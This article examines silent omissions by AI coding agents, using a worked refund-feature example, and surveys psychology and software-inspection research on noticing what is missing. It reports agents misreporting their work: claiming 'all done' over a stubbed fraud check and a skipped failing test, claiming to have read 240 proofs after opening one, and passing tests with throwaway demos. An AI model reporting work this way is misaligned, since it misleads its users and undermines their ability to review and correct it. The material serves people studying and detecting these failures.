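# Detecting what an AI agent silently left out of a delegated task

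## What a silent omission is

A silent omission is a required part of a task that an AI agent leaves undone without saying so. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can open files, run commands and edit code over many steps. People now delegate whole tasks to agents. For example, a developer describes a feature in ordinary language, turns to something else, and comes back to a finished change and a message summarizing it. Because the developer did not watch the work, most of what they know about it comes from the agent.

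The message is the agent's work report, its own account of what it did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) break such reports into claims, or checkable statements. These claims can be checked against the action record, the log of the agent's tool calls and their results (such as files opened, commands run and errors returned). The software around the agent writes this record automatically, so it can serve as evidence against the report, which the agent writes itself. An overclaim is a statement in the report that the record contradicts.

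Omissions differ from commission errors, in which the agent did the thing but did it wrongly. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), a study of failures that reusable instruction files cause in agents, has a workable test for telling them apart. The error is one of commission if the finished product contains a concrete but wrong version of the required element, and one of omission if the element is absent. A refund that pays out the wrong sum is a commission error, and a reader can see it by finding the right line. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, sorts users' complaints about a coding assistant and separates omission from misunderstanding, where the assistant went in the wrong direction, and overaction, where it did more than the user wanted. In its example of an omission complaint, a user asks whether the assistant forgot to add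 a database index. These categories can overlap. An agent that misreads a requirement may leave part of it out, and the missing half of a half-built feature is an omission.

An omission is silent when the agent's report doesn't tell the reader that anything is missing. If the report says that the agent did not build some part, the omission is disclosed, and the person can decide what to do about it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which agents were given folders of files to review. It sorts the reports of incomplete reviews by whether they admitted the gap, left it unmentioned, or claimed full coverage. The last two are both silent omissions, but an unmentioned gap can be harder to catch than a false claim. One agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, reviewed a payments service before release and reported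 that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, and every number in its statement of scope was correct, but the agent had never opened 85 of the modules.

Disclosure also comes in degrees. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes reports whose limitations sections mention the undone work in wording that hides the fact that the agent simply skipped it. It is doubtful that this should count as disclosure. By contrast, one agent in the trials by Smyth and colleagues gave the number of mathematical proofs it had read line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review.

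### Forms of omission

The simplest form is a dropped requirement. In a case that Yang and colleagues took from a real session, a user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing domains. The agent changed one form and the code behind it, saw the build pass, and reported that all changes were in place. But separate controls on the same page for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

A stub is a function that exists in name but has no real implementation. *Decalage* (2026), which examined code by small language models, found functions with empty bodies, functions that only print something, and functions that have a comment about what would happen "in a real implementation" in place of the logic. *RealBench* (2026), a test of models on whole code repositories, also reports placeholder code that does nothing in core modules. The rule for identifying stubs in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable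 Than Human Code?* (2026) catches functions that raise a "not implemented" error or pair a return value with a note such as TODO. It doesn't count a function that only returns a constant unless the function also contains wording of that kind. This is reasonable because some functions should return a constant, but the rule can miss stubs that have no such wording.

Placeholder data and mocks are similar to stubs. A mock stands in for a real component, and it is often the right choice in tests, for example to avoid charging a real credit card. It misleads when it replaces the component being tested or is left in the delivered software. One agent in the collection of Yang and colleagues rebuilt a plugin, tested its start-up against a mock in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung the next time the user tried it. Greenblatt reports a similar problem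 with data, in which agents building software exploits simulated parts of the attack and then presented mostly simulated results as full successes.

Some requirements cover steps the agent should take along the way, and skipping them leaves less evidence. Greenblatt had an agent plan and carry out the conversion of a code base to asynchronous operation, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The plan included testing the changes. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but never connected them to the rest of the program, and it tested nothing. The existing tests kept passing because they still ran the old code.

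An agent given a batch of items can process only some of them and report on all of them. In the trials by Smyth and colleagues, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, was supposed to vet 240 proofs. It opened one and reported having read all 240 in full.

The last form affects the tests used to check the work. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the product and check its behaviour. A test usually contains at least one assertion, the line that states what must be true for the test to pass. An agent can delete the assertion, loosen it, or mark the whole test to be skipped. It can also write a test that passes whatever the product does, because the test has fallbacks or catches errors too broadly. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) calls this hedging.

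### The refund task

Suppose that a developer at an online shop asks an agent to add refunds to the shop's payment service, and lists eight requirements.

| No. | Requirement | What the agent delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff can refund an order from the admin page | Built |
| 2 | A refund can be full or partial | Built |
| 3 | Refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid | Built |
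| 4 | Only staff with refund permission can issue one | Built |
| 5 | The customer gets an email | Built |
| 6 | A fraud check clears each refund before money moves | A stub that always returns "safe" |
| 7 | An audit log records who refunded what, and when | Nothing |
| 8 | The whole test suite passes, including the team's test that a request sent twice pays out once | That test failed, and the agent marked it as skipped |

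The agent reports "all done". When the developer tries the feature, nothing crashes, the money goes back and the email arrives. The stubbed fraud check will make no difference until someone attempts fraud. The missing log may go unnoticed for months, until an accountant asks who approved a particular refund.

The agent submits its work as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch, or line of development, into another. The pull request's conversation page contains the description of the change, which here is the agent's work report. Separate pages show the automated test results and, under "Files changed", the diff.

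A diff is a comparison of two versions of a set of files. The manual of Git, the version-control program on which GitHub rests, describes its diff command as showing the changes between them. The notation is simple, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 8. Diffs* explains: a plus sign marks an added line, a minus sign a removed one, and a line that starts with a space is the same in both versions and is there for context. The core of the refund diff might look like this:

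```
+def fraud_check(order, amount):
+    return "safe"
+
+def refund(order, amount, staff):
+    require_permission(staff, "refund")
+    require_within_balance(order, amount)
+    if fraud_check(order, amount) == "safe":
+        gateway.pay_back(order.payment, amount)
+        email_customer(order, amount)

+@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky")
 def test_repeated_request_pays_once():
```

A reader who looks at `fraud_check` in the diff can see that it ignores both the order and the amount, although no comment marks it as a stub and the code that calls it looks normal. The skipped test is also visible, as one added line above an otherwise unchanged test. The missing audit log doesn't appear in the diff at all, because the agent wrote no code for it and there was none to remove. If the agent had deleted an existing audit log, the diff would show every deleted line.

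A reviewer can still work out that the audit log is missing by checking the diff against requirement 7. The reviewer needs the list of requirements to do this, because the diff could be identical for a shop that never wanted an audit log.

The same is largely true of existing code that should have changed but didn't. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the search page still sent its own limit of 100, which overrode the new default. A diff of that edit shows the new default but not the line that overrides it.

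The automated tests do not help with the refund either. Test tools do not normally count a skipped test as a failure, and nobody has written a test for the audit log, so the results page shows no failures. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software from incomplete requests, the instructions state that passing the public checks does not establish that all requirements are complete. They also tell the agent to identify anything unfinished.

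### Work, report and reviewer

The refund task raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the agent did the work, whether its report was true, and whether the reviewer noticed. The agent did not do all the work and its report was false, but whether the reviewer noticed is still an open question. Other combinations are fairly common. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can report accurately on an unfinished task or inaccurately on a finished one. One of their agents correctly created four to-do files, but then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the new total was 10.

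*AgentSWE* (2026), in which agents had to build or improve other agents, provides the opposite case. Of the final reports it checked, 21 admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them. All nine unsupported reports claimed the task was complete. One of these, by an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also left out four regressions (things that had worked better before) that the agent had recorded for the version it delivered. Checking each statement in a report is not enough to catch such omissions, because every statement can be true while something important is missing.

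Whether the reviewer notices the omission is a separate matter, and people are worse at noticing than they tend to expect. A reviewer may catch an omission that the report hides, or overlook one that it discloses late in the text.

None of this depends on what the agent intended. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim by the conflict between report and record, without inferring motive, and there is good reason to treat omissions the same way, because agents do lose things by oversight. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) examined why agents had failed to implement 1,000 requirements. It attributed 27.9% of the failures to the agent overlooking the requirement from the start, and another 1.9% to the agent losing track of information or planned work during a long run.

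Oversight probably doesn't fully explain these omissions. Greenblatt found that when agents had reported a task as finished and were then asked whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not, so they evidently had access to the information. Greenblatt does not think this is deliberate sabotage, and is unsure how far the agent "knew" in any useful sense while writing the report. The cause makes no difference to the shop, which is missing the log either way, but it matters more to whoever trains the next model.

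### What each kind of study can reveal

Experiments on people can test whether reviewers notice an omission. Psychologists can remove something from a scene or text and record who notices. Software researchers can deliberately put a fault or gap, called a planted defect, into a document or program and record who finds it. Because the experimenters know what they removed or planted, they can measure how often people overlook it. These experiments don't measure how often agents leave such gaps.

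Logs of real sessions come closer to ordinary use. Collections such as *SWE-chat* (2026) hold conversations between developers and coding agents, often with the agent's tool calls, so researchers can compare a report with the record. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a breakdown only where the developer objected to it in the conversation, so its figures exclude omissions that nobody noticed, the kind of most interest here. Yang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also drawing reports at random, whether or not a user complained. Public pull requests are far more plentiful than session logs and are good evidence of tests that agents deleted or skipped. However, like diffs, they are weak evidence of things never written, and they often come without the original request.

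In a controlled trial, the researchers set the task, so they know what it requires and can count what the agent did and compare that with its report. They can also check whether a good score means that the work exists. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked agents to build a software library and found that, when agents had access to the tests while working, they could pass them with a throwaway demo while the library itself was unused or missing. Such trials seldom include a human reviewer, and the researchers choose the tasks, so the rates they find may not carry over to other work.

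Program analysis is narrower. It can show which lines of existing code run during the tests, and whether the tests would fail if a small fault were deliberately introduced. It could expose the gap left by the skipped refund test, but it can't detect the missing audit log, because there is no code to analyse. Research on training examines why an agent would write "all done" at all, and in particular what it learns when the grader sees only the result.

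## Laboratory experiments on noticing what is absent

Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that animals and people learn more readily from the presence of something than from its absence. Their experiments use pigeons, letter cards and descriptions of bicycles, not software, but they help explain how a developer can read the refund diff carefully and never think of the audit log.

### The feature-positive effect

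In the basic experiment, a pigeon learns to tell apart two lighted keys that it can peck, one of which has a small mark on it, such as a black dot. For some birds, pecking brings food only when the dot is present, and for the others, only when it is absent. Birds in both groups can tell whether food is available by checking for the dot. But in experiments of this kind, Jenkins and Sainsbury (1969) found that pigeons learned faster when the mark meant food than when its absence did. In *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, Sainsbury (1969) reported that only the birds that got food with the mark learned to tell the displays apart. Psychologists call this advantage of presence over absence the feature-positive effect.

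In the usual comparison, the key goes dark between trials and no food comes, so birds have many chances to learn that an absence means no food. Hearst and Wolff (1989), in *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, removed these pauses. The key stayed green throughout, and either the appearance or the disappearance of a small white square signaled food. In one version, all seven birds trained on the appearance had met the learning criterion (at least 90% of counted pecks in the periods when food was due) by the fourth day, compared with only one of the seven trained on the disappearance. The pauses therefore can't fully explain why birds learn more easily from an appearance than from a disappearance.

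Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) established the feature-positive effect in human adults. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes a typical study of theirs. Participants saw a series of cards with four symbols each, guessed whether each card was "good", and learned whether they had guessed correctly. For one group a card was good if it had a triangle, and for the other if it had no triangle. The first group needed 17.8 cards on average to discover the rule, and the second needed 62.9.

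A classroom exercise on a teaching page called *Concepts* illustrates how hard it is to notice an absence. Students see pairs of numbers, such as 147 and 239, then 724 and 639, and have to pick the correct number in each pair. Most students find the rule within ten pairs if the correct number is always the one containing a 4, but they almost certainly won't find it within twenty if it is always the one without a 4, even though the pairs contain the same information.

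One explanation Rassin discusses is that a person only has to recognize a cue that is present but has to recall one that is absent, and there is no limit to what might be absent. Nobody had tested this or the competing explanations when Rassin wrote. The explanation fits the refund task rather well, since a diff lacks countless things and someone has to consult the requirements to narrow them down.

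Later experiments have mostly reproduced the effect, though often in a weaker form. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986) found it in adults who had to notice whether two letters on a card matched. Richardson and Massel (1982) taught the same people both kinds of rule, and the learners needed 39 trials for a present letter and 59 for an absent one. However, the difference disappeared when people learned a rule about a letter's presence and then one about the same letter's absence. Practice may explain some of this, but the result also suggests that absence is much less of an obstacle once people know which thing matters.

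Rassin's own test found a small effect. The 82 students got ten puzzles, each with ten rows of symbols on one page, and had to work out what predicted the appearance of a cat. On average they solved 2.93 of the five puzzles in which the clue was the presence of a symbol and 2.52 of the five in which it was the absence of one. About 40% did better with present symbols, another 40% showed no difference, and 20% did better with absent ones. The students could see all ten rows at once, so they didn't have to remember earlier examples, which might be why the gap was much narrower than in 1980.

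The feature-positive effect can reverse. *Effects of feature size and pretraining on the feature-positive effect in pigeons* reports that birds learned faster from a mark's presence when it covered 0.5% of the display, but faster from its absence when it covered 7%. In Rassin's *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence* (2014), participants did better with absent cues after being told in the instructions that the solution might lie in something missing.

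### Searching for a known absence

Treisman and Souther (1985), in *Search Asymmetry*, told participants what to look for, whereas people in the learning experiments have to work it out. Eight students looked at displays of 1, 6 or 12 circles and pressed a key to report whether a target was among them. In one condition the target was a circle with a short vertical line through its base, and the other circles had no line. In the other condition the target was the only circle without a line.

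When the target had the line, each additional circle added about 4.0 milliseconds to the students' search time. When they were looking for a circle without the line, each additional circle added 19.7 milliseconds if the target was present and 38.9 if it was absent. Treisman and Souther concluded that the visual system registers a line anywhere in the display at once, so a lone line seems to jump out, but viewers have to check the circles one by one to find one that lacks a line. The time per circle roughly doubled when there was no target because viewers had to check every circle, whereas they could stop when they found a target, on average about halfway through.

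In the displays of 12, the students also missed 13.9% of the targets without a line, even though they knew exactly what would be missing. Their error rates were below 4% in every other condition. The experimenters had asked them to be quick, so a patient reviewer might do better. But a reviewer looking for the one function that lacks a permission check, among many that have it, faces the same kind of item-by-item search.

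Other experiments test whether people notice changes to something they have seen before. Hearst and Wolff, summarizing work by Agostinelli and colleagues (1986) and several other groups, write that people detected or identified additions better than deletions under many but not all conditions. A diff largely removes this disadvantage for deleted lines, but not for a developer who opens only the finished file.

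### Giving absent evidence too little weight

People can also know that something is absent and give its absence too little weight. In *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime* (2013), Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues gave 126 students 18 problems about two decks of 100 cards. A table showed how common each of several letters was in each deck. The students then learned which letters were on a card from a randomly chosen deck and which were not. They had to decide which deck the card probably came from, or answer that both were equally likely.

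If the two decks are equally likely and the letters occur independently within each deck, Bayes' rule gives the correct answer by multiplying the odds from each clue. Suppose each deck has 100 cards, and 80 cards in deck 1 have a B, against 20 in deck 2. A card with a B then favours deck 1 by 4 to 1. Suppose also that 90 cards in deck 1 have a G, against 10 in deck 2. Then 10 cards in deck 1 lack a G, against 90 in deck 2, so a card without a G favours deck 2 by 9 to 1. A card with a B and no G therefore favours deck 2 by 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%, but anyone who considers only the printed letter will choose deck 1.

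Cherubini and colleagues designed every problem so that the present and absent letters pointed to different decks, and they balanced the strength of the two kinds of evidence. In the first of their three studies, students answered correctly about 66% of the time when the present letters pointed to the right deck. When the absent letters pointed to the right deck, students were correct about 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among the three answers, and more than half of their answers were the wrong deck indicated by the present letters. In the third study, the researchers gave students the number of cards that lacked each letter, so that they did not have to subtract. Students were still correct more often when the present letters pointed to the right deck (60%) than when the absent letters did (about 26%).

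The materials in these studies stated which letters the card lacked, so participants did not have to notice an absence themselves. The studies are therefore relevant to disclosed omissions as well as silent ones. If the refund agent had written "no audit log" near the end of a long list of finished features, the developer might have read it and still thought the work was nearly done.

Evidence from professional judgments is more mixed. In *Out of sight, out of mind* (Eerland, Post and colleagues, 2012), people who read a criminal case file remembered and used forensic evidence more when it was present than when it was absent. Eerland and Rassin (2012) only partly confirmed the effect in law students who judged a file about a fistfight. Christensen-Szalansky and Bushyhead (1981) studied physicians in a real clinic and found no significant tendency to underrate absent symptoms. They were cautious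 about this result because a symptom's absence may have tended to coincide with an important visible symptom. Physicians may also do better because they know which symptoms to expect.

### Omission neglect

Consumer researchers call a similar failure omission neglect, which is insensitivity to missing information. A shopper who knows three good things about a car and nothing about its safety or repair record should have a moderate opinion of it, but often has one as strong as if the description had been complete. In an experiment by Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992), people with low or moderate knowledge of cameras gave a camera similar ratings, with similar confidence, whether they had read about a few good features or many.

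Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, propose that people take their criteria for judging something from its description. They had 171 students each read one of two sets of four comments about a bicycle, with each set covering different features. They then took the comments away and asked the students to list the features that matter most in any bicycle. On average, the students listed 2.25 features from the set they had read and 1.23 from the other set.

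This resembles an older result about fault trees, the branching diagrams engineers use to show the possible causes of a failure. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to imagine 100 occasions on which a car failed to start and to estimate how many were due to each cause. Some people got a list of six causes, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, plus a category for all other problems. Others got a list with only three of those causes and the same catch-all. Anyone who noticed that causes were missing should have added those causes' share to the catch-all, but people instead gave higher estimates to the causes still on the list.

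Sanbonmatsu and colleagues adapted this design to judgments of a car, which allows a rough measure of the error. Ninety-eight business students read about three good features of a car, then divided 100 percentage points of importance between a list of features and a category for all others. When the list had nine features, the three described features received a total of 34.7%, leaving about 65% for everything else. When the list had only those three, everything else received about 19%.

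One objection is that the participants were following the ordinary rules of conversation. Speakers are supposed to mention what is relevant, so a listener can reasonably assume that the features in a description are the important ones. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues reply that this can't be the full explanation, because students who knew a lot about bicycles should have made the same assumption, yet they favoured the features they had read about less. There were only 18 such students, so the reply is not very strong. The objection matters little for delegated work, because a developer who reasonably assumes that the agent's report covers everything important will still not notice that the audit log was left out.

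Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) argue in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that even people who detect an omission often fill it with an inference, which makes them feel more certain than they should. In the refund task, the developer might notice that the report never mentions logging and conclude that the agent must have handled it, since it did everything else so neatly.

### What makes people more sensitive to omissions

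Having a second item to compare against helps people notice what is absent. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues had 83 students rate a car from −4 to +4 after reading about three of its good features. Students who read only about that car gave it 1.29. Students who also read about another car, with six different good features, gave the first car 0.66, and they no longer treated its three features as more important than the rest.

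A list of criteria had a larger effect. Students who first considered all nine features rated the car at 0.31, compared with 1.65 for those who considered only the three features in the description. (The paper prints the two averages in the opposite order, but its text makes the direction clear.) Neither the full list nor the second car made students significantly less confident. These experiments therefore show that people form overly strong opinions from partial descriptions, but they are weaker evidence that people are also too confident in those opinions.

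Expertise probably helps for a similar reason, since an expert can recall a list of criteria from memory. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people detected omissions more often when they were thinking concretely rather than abstractly, and when a decision was near rather than distant. The experiments did not involve software review, but their results would favour asking "which line writes the log entry?" over asking whether the feature looks complete.

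More surprisingly, a good mood also seems to make people more sensitive to omissions. In *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions (2022)*, 39 students did a word-association task with either pleasant or neutral words, then read an incomplete description of a pen. Those given pleasant words were less inclined to buy the pen than those given neutral words, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The experiment was small, though three more in the same paper point the same way. Lower interest in a product is also only indirect evidence that someone noticed what the description left out, a common weakness in this literature.

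### Omission bias

Omission neglect is easy to confuse with omission bias, a tendency to judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) described a tennis player who knows that an opponent is allergic to a certain food. In one version the player recommends the food, and in the other the opponent happens to order it and the player stays silent. Most participants thought the recommendation was more immoral than the silence. Researchers dispute how general the bias is, and Connolly and Reb (2003) did not find it in decisions about vaccination, which had been a standard example.

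Participants in experiments on omission bias know what the person failed to do, so the bias could affect a reviewer only after they notice that something is missing. A developer who finds that the audit log is missing, and treats this as less serious than a log that records the wrong names, may be showing omission bias. Approving the pull request without thinking of the log is a different problem, which being stricter about inaction would not solve.

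### Reviewing with the request at hand

The participants in these experiments were mostly students doing short tasks with nothing at stake. More importantly, the people who rated cars and bicycles had no written specification to compare the descriptions against, whereas the developer at the online shop has one. The findings on omission neglect therefore apply more directly to a developer who reads the agent's report first and uses it to decide what to check than to one who starts from the requirements and looks for each in turn, as software inspectors do with a checklist.

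The nine-feature list is the closest these experiments come to such a review. The students received it after reading about the car but before rating it, and the list made their ratings more moderate. But it only reminded them that other features existed. They didn't have to check a large body of work for each item, where a requirement may have some code that doesn't fulfil it, like the stubbed fraud check. Treisman and Souther's students did have to search for a specific absence, and they missed some even in displays of 12 simple shapes.

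One difference from the laboratory tasks may make people worse at noticing omissions in practice. No car advertisement in these studies claimed to list everything a buyer should know, but the refund agent told the developer that it was "all done". A false assurance like this gives the reader a reason to stop looking, and that reason is likely to be stronger the more someone relies on automated help.

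## Inspection experiments on missing requirements and missing code

Software inspectors are better placed than the shoppers in the consumer studies, because they usually have a document that describes what should exist. Inspection is a structured way of finding faults by reading. In the process that Michael Fagan published in 1976, several reviewers prepare by reading a document or program separately, then look for faults together at a meeting, and the author fixes them. In some later versions, reviewers note faults while reading alone, and the meeting mainly combines their lists. In *A Review of Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) found universal agreement that inspections detect defects effectively, but considered the economics of inspection uncertain.

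### Omission and commission in software

Researchers studying which faults reviewers overlook took some of their fault categories from analyses of errors in real projects. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) used a scheme from earlier work by Basili and Perricone. The scheme separates faults of omission, such as forgetting to assign a value to a variable, from faults of commission, such as a calculation that adds where it should subtract.

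Faults in requirements documents can also be divided into omission and commission, where an omission is important information that the author left unstated. Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* lists four kinds of omission: missing functionality, missing performance, missing environment and missing interface. Its commission faults include incorrect, inconsistent or ambiguous information. Neither scheme distinguishes gaps the author disclosed from gaps the author didn't.

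Deciding whether a fault is an omission involves some judgment. In one program in Basili and Selby's experiment, a routine for reversing a list copied the last items over the first ones but never copied the first ones to the end. They counted this as an omission, presumably because half of the exchange was missing, but a user would see an incorrectly reversed list. They acknowledge that another analyst might have classified the faults differently.

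### Omitted logic in working systems

Glass (1981), in *Persistent Software Errors*, studied which errors escape early checks and surface only once software is in use. Glass read the 100 most recent problem reports from each of two software systems for military aircraft. The larger system had about half a million instructions and, at its peak, 150 programmers. Glass based the error categories on the reports rather than on an existing list.

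Omitted logic, code that should have been present but wasn't, accounted for 60 of the 200 errors. The next largest category, failure to reset data, had 23, but Glass notes that these were almost always cases of omitted logic too, so the two figures can't be added. Typically, a condition didn't account for some flag, or the code never returned a variable to its starting value after using it. These are small gaps inside features that otherwise exist. The refund service would have such a gap if its code checked the size of each refund but didn't subtract earlier refunds on the same order.

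Glass thought that programmers had failed to keep track of all the interrelationships in a large system, and recommended peer review, careful desk checking and tests driven by comprehensive specifications. But the study doesn't show that omissions escape review more often than other errors, because it doesn't count the errors found earlier. If omissions made up 30% of all errors at the start and reviewers caught every kind equally well, omissions would still make up 30% of the survivors. The blog johndcook quotes a later estimate by Glass that roughly 35% of software defects come from missing logic paths. The two figures may not be comparable, but they are no evidence that omissions are unusually common among surviving errors.

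*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (acolyer, 2017) summarizes a 1993 study by Lutz that found similar gaps in the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. About half of the safety-related program faults were functions that existed but behaved incorrectly. Others were required operations that the software lacked, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. A program without such a check works normally until bad data arrive, much as the refund service does until someone attempts fraud.

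### Three ways of checking a program

In a 1987 journal article, Basili and Selby tested whether the way people check a program affects which faults they find. Their participants were 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, with an average of ten years' experience, and 42 advanced students. Each person checked three of four programs, using a different method for each. The programs, which were between 145 and 365 lines long, were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list operations and a program that maintained a database of references. Together they had 34 faults, 10 of omission and 24 of commission.

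In code reading, participants had the specification and the source code but did not run the program. They worked out what each small part did, combined these descriptions into one of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, they had the specification and could run the program but did not see its code. They chose inputs from the specification, including values at the edges of what it allowed, and looked for wrong output. In structural testing, they started from the code and chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once. They received the specification only after they had run the program, and then compared the output with it.

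Functional testers found 61% of the omission faults on average, code readers about 56%, and structural testers 39%. The difference between functional testing and code reading was not statistically significant, but both did significantly better than structural testing. When participants used structural testing, 44% found no omission faults. The methods differed less on commission faults. Code readers and functional testers each found about 54% of these, and structural testers found 44%.

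The plotting program shows why structural testing did worse. Its specification allowed points with positive or negative coordinates, but the program ignored every point with a negative *y*-value. Someone choosing inputs from the specification would naturally try a negative value and see that the point was missing from the graph. A code reader could notice that the program stopped plotting once *y* fell below zero. But a structural tester looked for inputs that would run the existing statements, and no statement handled negative *y*-values. Structural testers still found some omissions, probably because they eventually saw the specification and some of their output happened to reveal a gap.

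Even when their inputs exposed a fault, functional and structural testers often missed it, reporting only about 70% of the faults that their own output revealed. After each session, the professionals estimated on average that they had found 75% of the program's faults, when they had found about 50%. The code readers' estimates followed their actual results fairly closely (a correlation of 0.79), but the functional testers' estimates did not correlate with their results. A functional tester's feeling of having checked enough was therefore very weak evidence of thoroughness, even though functional testing was as good as any method at exposing omissions.

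### Inspecting the requirements themselves

The code readers could compare a program with its specification, but people who inspect a specification often have no such reference and must rely on their own knowledge or on inconsistencies in the document to notice missing information.

*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested three methods of finding faults in software requirements with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Teams of three inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels in a steam generator (24 pages, with 42 known faults) and one for a car's cruise control (31 pages, with 26). The researchers had not planted any of the faults. Reviewers read alone for up to two hours, then met as a team to combine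 their findings.

Ad hoc reviewers had only a list of fault types. Checklist reviewers also had detailed questions, such as whether all interfaces were clearly defined. Each member of a scenario team followed a different procedure for finding one class of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and another for missing or ambiguous ones.

The table gives the average share of known faults that the teams found.

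| Specification | Method | Student teams | Professional teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level monitor | Ad hoc | 43% | 24% |
| Water level monitor | Checklist | 41% | 17% |
| Water level monitor | Scenarios | 57% | 43% |
| Cruise control | Ad hoc | 31% | 27% |
| Cruise control | Checklist | 24% | 15% |
| Cruise control | Scenarios | 45% | 33% |

Porter and Votta report that, across both documents, scenarios raised the detection rate from 35% to 51% among students and from 21% to 38% among professionals. The professional results come from only two teams for each combination of document and method. All these rates count omissions together with other faults, so they don't show how much the search for missing functions contributed.

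In the requirements inspections, checklist reviewers did no better than ad hoc reviewers, and among the professionals they did significantly worse. This is surprising because a list of features made people's judgments more moderate in the car experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues. Porter and Votta argue that checklist questions are too general and give the reader no concrete way to answer them. The list in the car experiment named the particular features that the description had left out, whereas a reviewer asked "Are all functions present?" still has to think of the functions.

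The team meetings did not help either. Reviewers found a few new faults there, but the teams failed to record about as many faults that individual reviewers had found while reading alone.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the benefit of scenarios. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, found no evidence that scenarios improved performance. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different*, summarize two more replications with the same documents. One at Linköping with 24 participants found no benefit. Another at Strathclyde with 50 participants found a benefit for the cruise control document but not for the water monitor document. The clearly positive results came from Porter, Votta and their colleagues, who had developed the method.

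Regnell and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Hayes (1999), which found that the size of the effect varied between the experiments. Hayes suggested this might be because participants in the successful studies knew the specification's notation better, or because they lived in the United States, where cruise control was more common than in Europe. The data could not test either explanation, but both are plausible for omissions. A reader who has never used cruise control is less likely to notice that a specification omits what should happen when the driver brakes.

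### Perspective-based reading

In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tested a related method. Each reviewer takes the point of view of someone who will later depend on the document, and has to produce something from it. A reviewer acting as a tester writes tests, one acting as a designer drafts a high-level design, and one acting as a user drafts a manual. Reviewers record a defect when they get stuck because the document lacks something they need.

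The tester takes one requirement at a time and makes up tests that would show whether a finished program satisfies it. While doing so, the tester considers five questions:

1. Is there enough information to identify what to test and how to judge the result?
2. Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
3. Will the test yield the correct value in the correct units?
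4. Could a programmer interpret the requirement in another way, and would that affect the test?
5. Does the requirement make sense, given the general description and what the reader knows about the application?

In the refund task, requirement 6 calls for a fraud check that clears each refund before money moves. To test this, the reviewer needs at least one refund that the check should block. The requirements list doesn't explain what makes a refund suspicious, so the reviewer can't write the test and has found a gap in the request. The list also doesn't cover what information the check receives, which the designer would have to decide, or what staff see when it blocks a refund, which the manual writer would have to explain.

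Once the developer has settled what counts as suspicious, the same test can expose an omission in the code. The agent's stub always returns "safe", so it will let through the refund it should have blocked. For requirement 7, the reviewer would issue a refund, look for the staff member's name in the audit log, and find that there is no log.

Basili and colleagues compared the method with the usual technique of reviewers at NASA, using documents of 16 to 27 pages that contained planted defects. Regnell and colleagues report that in two runs, with 12 and 13 participants, individual developers detected more defects with the new method in general documents, which described a cash machine and a parking garage. They did not do significantly better on documents about flight dynamics, the kind of software they built themselves. Simulated teams, formed by combining individual results, did better with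 the new method on both kinds of document. However, all participants used their usual technique before learning the new one, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Studies with students at Kaiserslautern and Maryland also found a benefit with the two general documents. At Maryland, however, reviewers using the method found fewer defects for the time they spent, and the most experienced reviewers did not benefit significantly. In a study at Trondheim, reviewers given a more detailed version of the method took longer and reported fewer possible defects.

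Regnell and colleagues tested the assumption that different perspectives reveal different defects. They assigned ten students to each of the three perspectives and found no significant difference in how many defects the groups found, how quickly they found them, or which defects they found. This counts against the claim that a team needs all three perspectives. It is weaker evidence about whether deriving tests or a design helps at all, since every group did something of this kind.

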